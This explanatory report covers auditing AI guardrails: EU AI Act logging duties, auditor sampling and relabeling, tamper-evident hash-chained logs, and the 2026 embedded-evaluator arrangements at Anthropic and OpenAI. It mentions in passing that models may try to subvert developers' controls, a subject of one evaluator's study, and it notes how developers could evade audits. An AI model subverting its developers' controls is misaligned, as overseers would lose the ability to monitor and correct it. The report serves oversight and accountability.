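The European Commission reports that online platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed. Anthropic's 10.6% is lower, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because most platform decisions concern posts rather than whole accounts. Neither rate includes decisions that nobody appealed.

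### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lives, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, requires otherwise. Article 21 lets authorities demand a provider's logs with a reasoned request.

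Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance after release, under a written plan. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights. Providers generally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

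An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses the Act lists, including recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

The company's assistant would not be high-risk just because someone could misuse it to attack a server. It probably would be high-risk if a customer adapted it to rank job applicants, and the customer could then take on the provider's duties. Even then, the logs might not be enough for an audit. For most high-risk systems, the Act doesn't explicitly require logs to contain the text of requests. An operator might therefore keep logged decisions for six months but delete the text after 30 days, so an auditor checking a five-month-old decision would have no text to relabel.

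Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had a separate duty to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also test it adversarially, reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission has had the power to fine these providers since August 2026. None of these duties requires providers to log every guardrail decision.

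The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to demonstrate compliance. Its safety chapter sets deadlines for initial incident reports, from 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 for serious harm to health. It also asks providers to monitor models after release and to give independent evaluators access to the models, but a provider could grant that access without showing anyone a sample of customers' traffic.

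### Audit laws and logging standards

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. How much auditors learn about guardrails will depend on whether they examine traffic or only confirm that a developer followed its written procedures.

Experience with online platforms suggests that compulsory audits can find real failures. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. It also requires them to tell people promptly what happened to their reports and how to challenge the decision. KPMG found that 43% of the 2024–25 audit reports gave a negative opinion on compliance with this second requirement. But a platform could notify everyone on time and still make poor decisions, so passing this part of the audit would not be evidence of accurate moderation.

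Technical standards offer limited help. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, reached full draft stage in 2025. NIST's general guide to security logs, SP 800-92, dates from 2006, with a draft revision issued in 2023. The guide covers how to collect, protect and store logs, which is useful for a guardrail, but not how to estimate what a classifier missed. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends monitoring after deployment, but it is voluntary.

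### What an auditor would do

An auditor of the company's guardrail would first check that the log is complete. Comparing it with billing records, as the company's safety case does, would reveal missing requests. The auditor could also send 300 test requests from ordinary accounts at random times and look for them in the log. If the log were losing 2% of all requests at random, at least one test request would almost certainly be missing. If it were losing 0.2%, all 300 would appear more than half the time. The billing comparison also matters because harmless test requests would not reveal that somebody had deleted only embarrassing entries.

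Next, the auditor would draw its own random sample, after the company has finalized the log. If the company chose the sample, or knew in advance which requests the auditor would select, it could leave out its worst mistakes.

The auditor's reviewers would then label the sample without seeing the guardrail's decisions or the company's labels. Suppose the company's reviewers find 3 misses in a sample of 30,000 allowed requests, which fits its claim of 90% recall, but the auditor's reviewers find 12 in the same sample. The auditor's count implies about 400 misses in the month and a recall of about 69%, with a 95% range of roughly 56% to 81%. The two teams should read the disputed requests together. If the policy is ambiguous, the company needs to clarify it before anyone quotes a recall figure. If the company's reviewers overlooked clear violations, its earlier audits are probably wrong too.

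An auditor can replay requests to test whether the log describes the guardrail that ran. In the web server example, the log records that classifier 3.2 scored the draft answer 0.82 and blocked it. If the archived copy of version 3.2 scores the same text 0.65, which is below the blocking threshold, the logged score, the logged version number or the archived copy is wrong. The auditor should also send test requests to the live service, since the archived copy may not be the one in use.

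Finally, the auditor would compare the version history with release records, threshold changes and the dates when blocks rose or fell. An evaluation loses much of its value if the developer changes the system afterwards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes such a case. OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards and that its external red-teaming confirmed the fix. But the UK's AI Security Institute could not verify the claim because it couldn't properly test the final configuration.

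### Tamper-evident logs

An auditor who arrives in June also needs to know that nobody has rewritten the entries from March. A tamper-evident log uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if one character changes. Each fingerprint covers the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

fingerprintₙ = H(fingerprintₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

If someone changes entry 4,471, its fingerprint and every later one will no longer match. The company could hide the change by recalculating those fingerprints, so it has to give the latest one to an outsider regularly. If it does this every midnight, it can still rewrite the current day's entries without detection, but not the previous day's.

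Arranging the fingerprints in a tree makes individual checks faster. The company can prove that one entry is among a million by supplying only about 20 fingerprints, because each step up the tree halves the number of branches.

A company can delete private text and keep the log tamper-evident if the log contains a fingerprint of the text instead of the text itself. The company should add a long random number to the text before calculating the fingerprint, because otherwise someone could guess a short message and check the guess against the fingerprint. When the company deletes both the text and the random number, the chain stays intact. The auditor can still confirm the time and the decision but can no longer judge whether the decision was right.

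An intact chain of fingerprints can't reveal a request that was never logged or an entry that was wrong when it was written. Service B in the first section, which missed 9,000 of 10,000 harmful requests, could have an intact tamper-evident log that marks all 9,000 as safe.

### Objections to wider access

Auditors who check allowed traffic read strangers' conversations, most of which are harmless. Developers also have legitimate reasons to keep some details of their guardrails secret.

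| Objection | Possible answer | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations contain private information | Auditors read pseudonymous samples on the provider's premises and remove no text | The text itself may identify someone |
| Even supervised reading is too intrusive | Auditors submit questions and receive only grouped results | They can't relabel individual cases |
| Some customers have zero data retention | A classifier labels a sample before deletion, with the customer's consent | Nobody can check the labels later |
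| Attackers could learn what the guardrail misses | The auditor publishes error rates, and withholds examples until the provider has fixed the weakness | The public can't check the examples in the meantime |
| Auditors could leak trade secrets | Limited redactions, which the auditor may disclose and dispute | Readers can't judge the missing evidence |

Anthropic's pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR, described earlier, returned only grouped results. It also excluded business and API customers, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. The same method could help an auditor look for unexpected kinds of use, but to estimate recall, someone independent has to read individual requests.

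Evaluators already have procedures for handling secrets. METR (2026) assigns information to six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within the organisation. These controls reduce the risk of leaks, though a developer still must trust the evaluator to follow them.

Redactions can protect a company from criticism as well as from competitors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the speed of AI development, not guardrails, but the terms of the review are relevant. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but METR was free to say so. Readers therefore at least know that important evidence is missing, which they could not learn from an ordinary company report. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam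 McCandlish accepts that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details could have helped others accelerate.

### The September 2026 pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Evaluators had often worked under tighter restrictions. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, for example, its post needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team.

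Unnamed sources cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating for strict control over publication under the new arrangements. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity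 non-profit, needs approval to publish.

Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic funds this work and already had a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

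OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their assignments are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which a team of six examines whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

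Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the program falls well short of Altman's pledge, because the assessors can't read internal Slack messages and face limits on whom they can interview. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but points out none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

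Anthropic has therefore come much closer to meeting its pledge than OpenAI has, at least in its arrangement with METR. But neither company has announced an independent audit of the requests its guardrails allow. OpenAI's first assessments focus on models in training and internal use, and Anthropic doesn't let even METR see customer data. The METR team could draw and label an audit sample inside Anthropic's offices without taking any text away, but Anthropic would first have to give the team access to some customer data.
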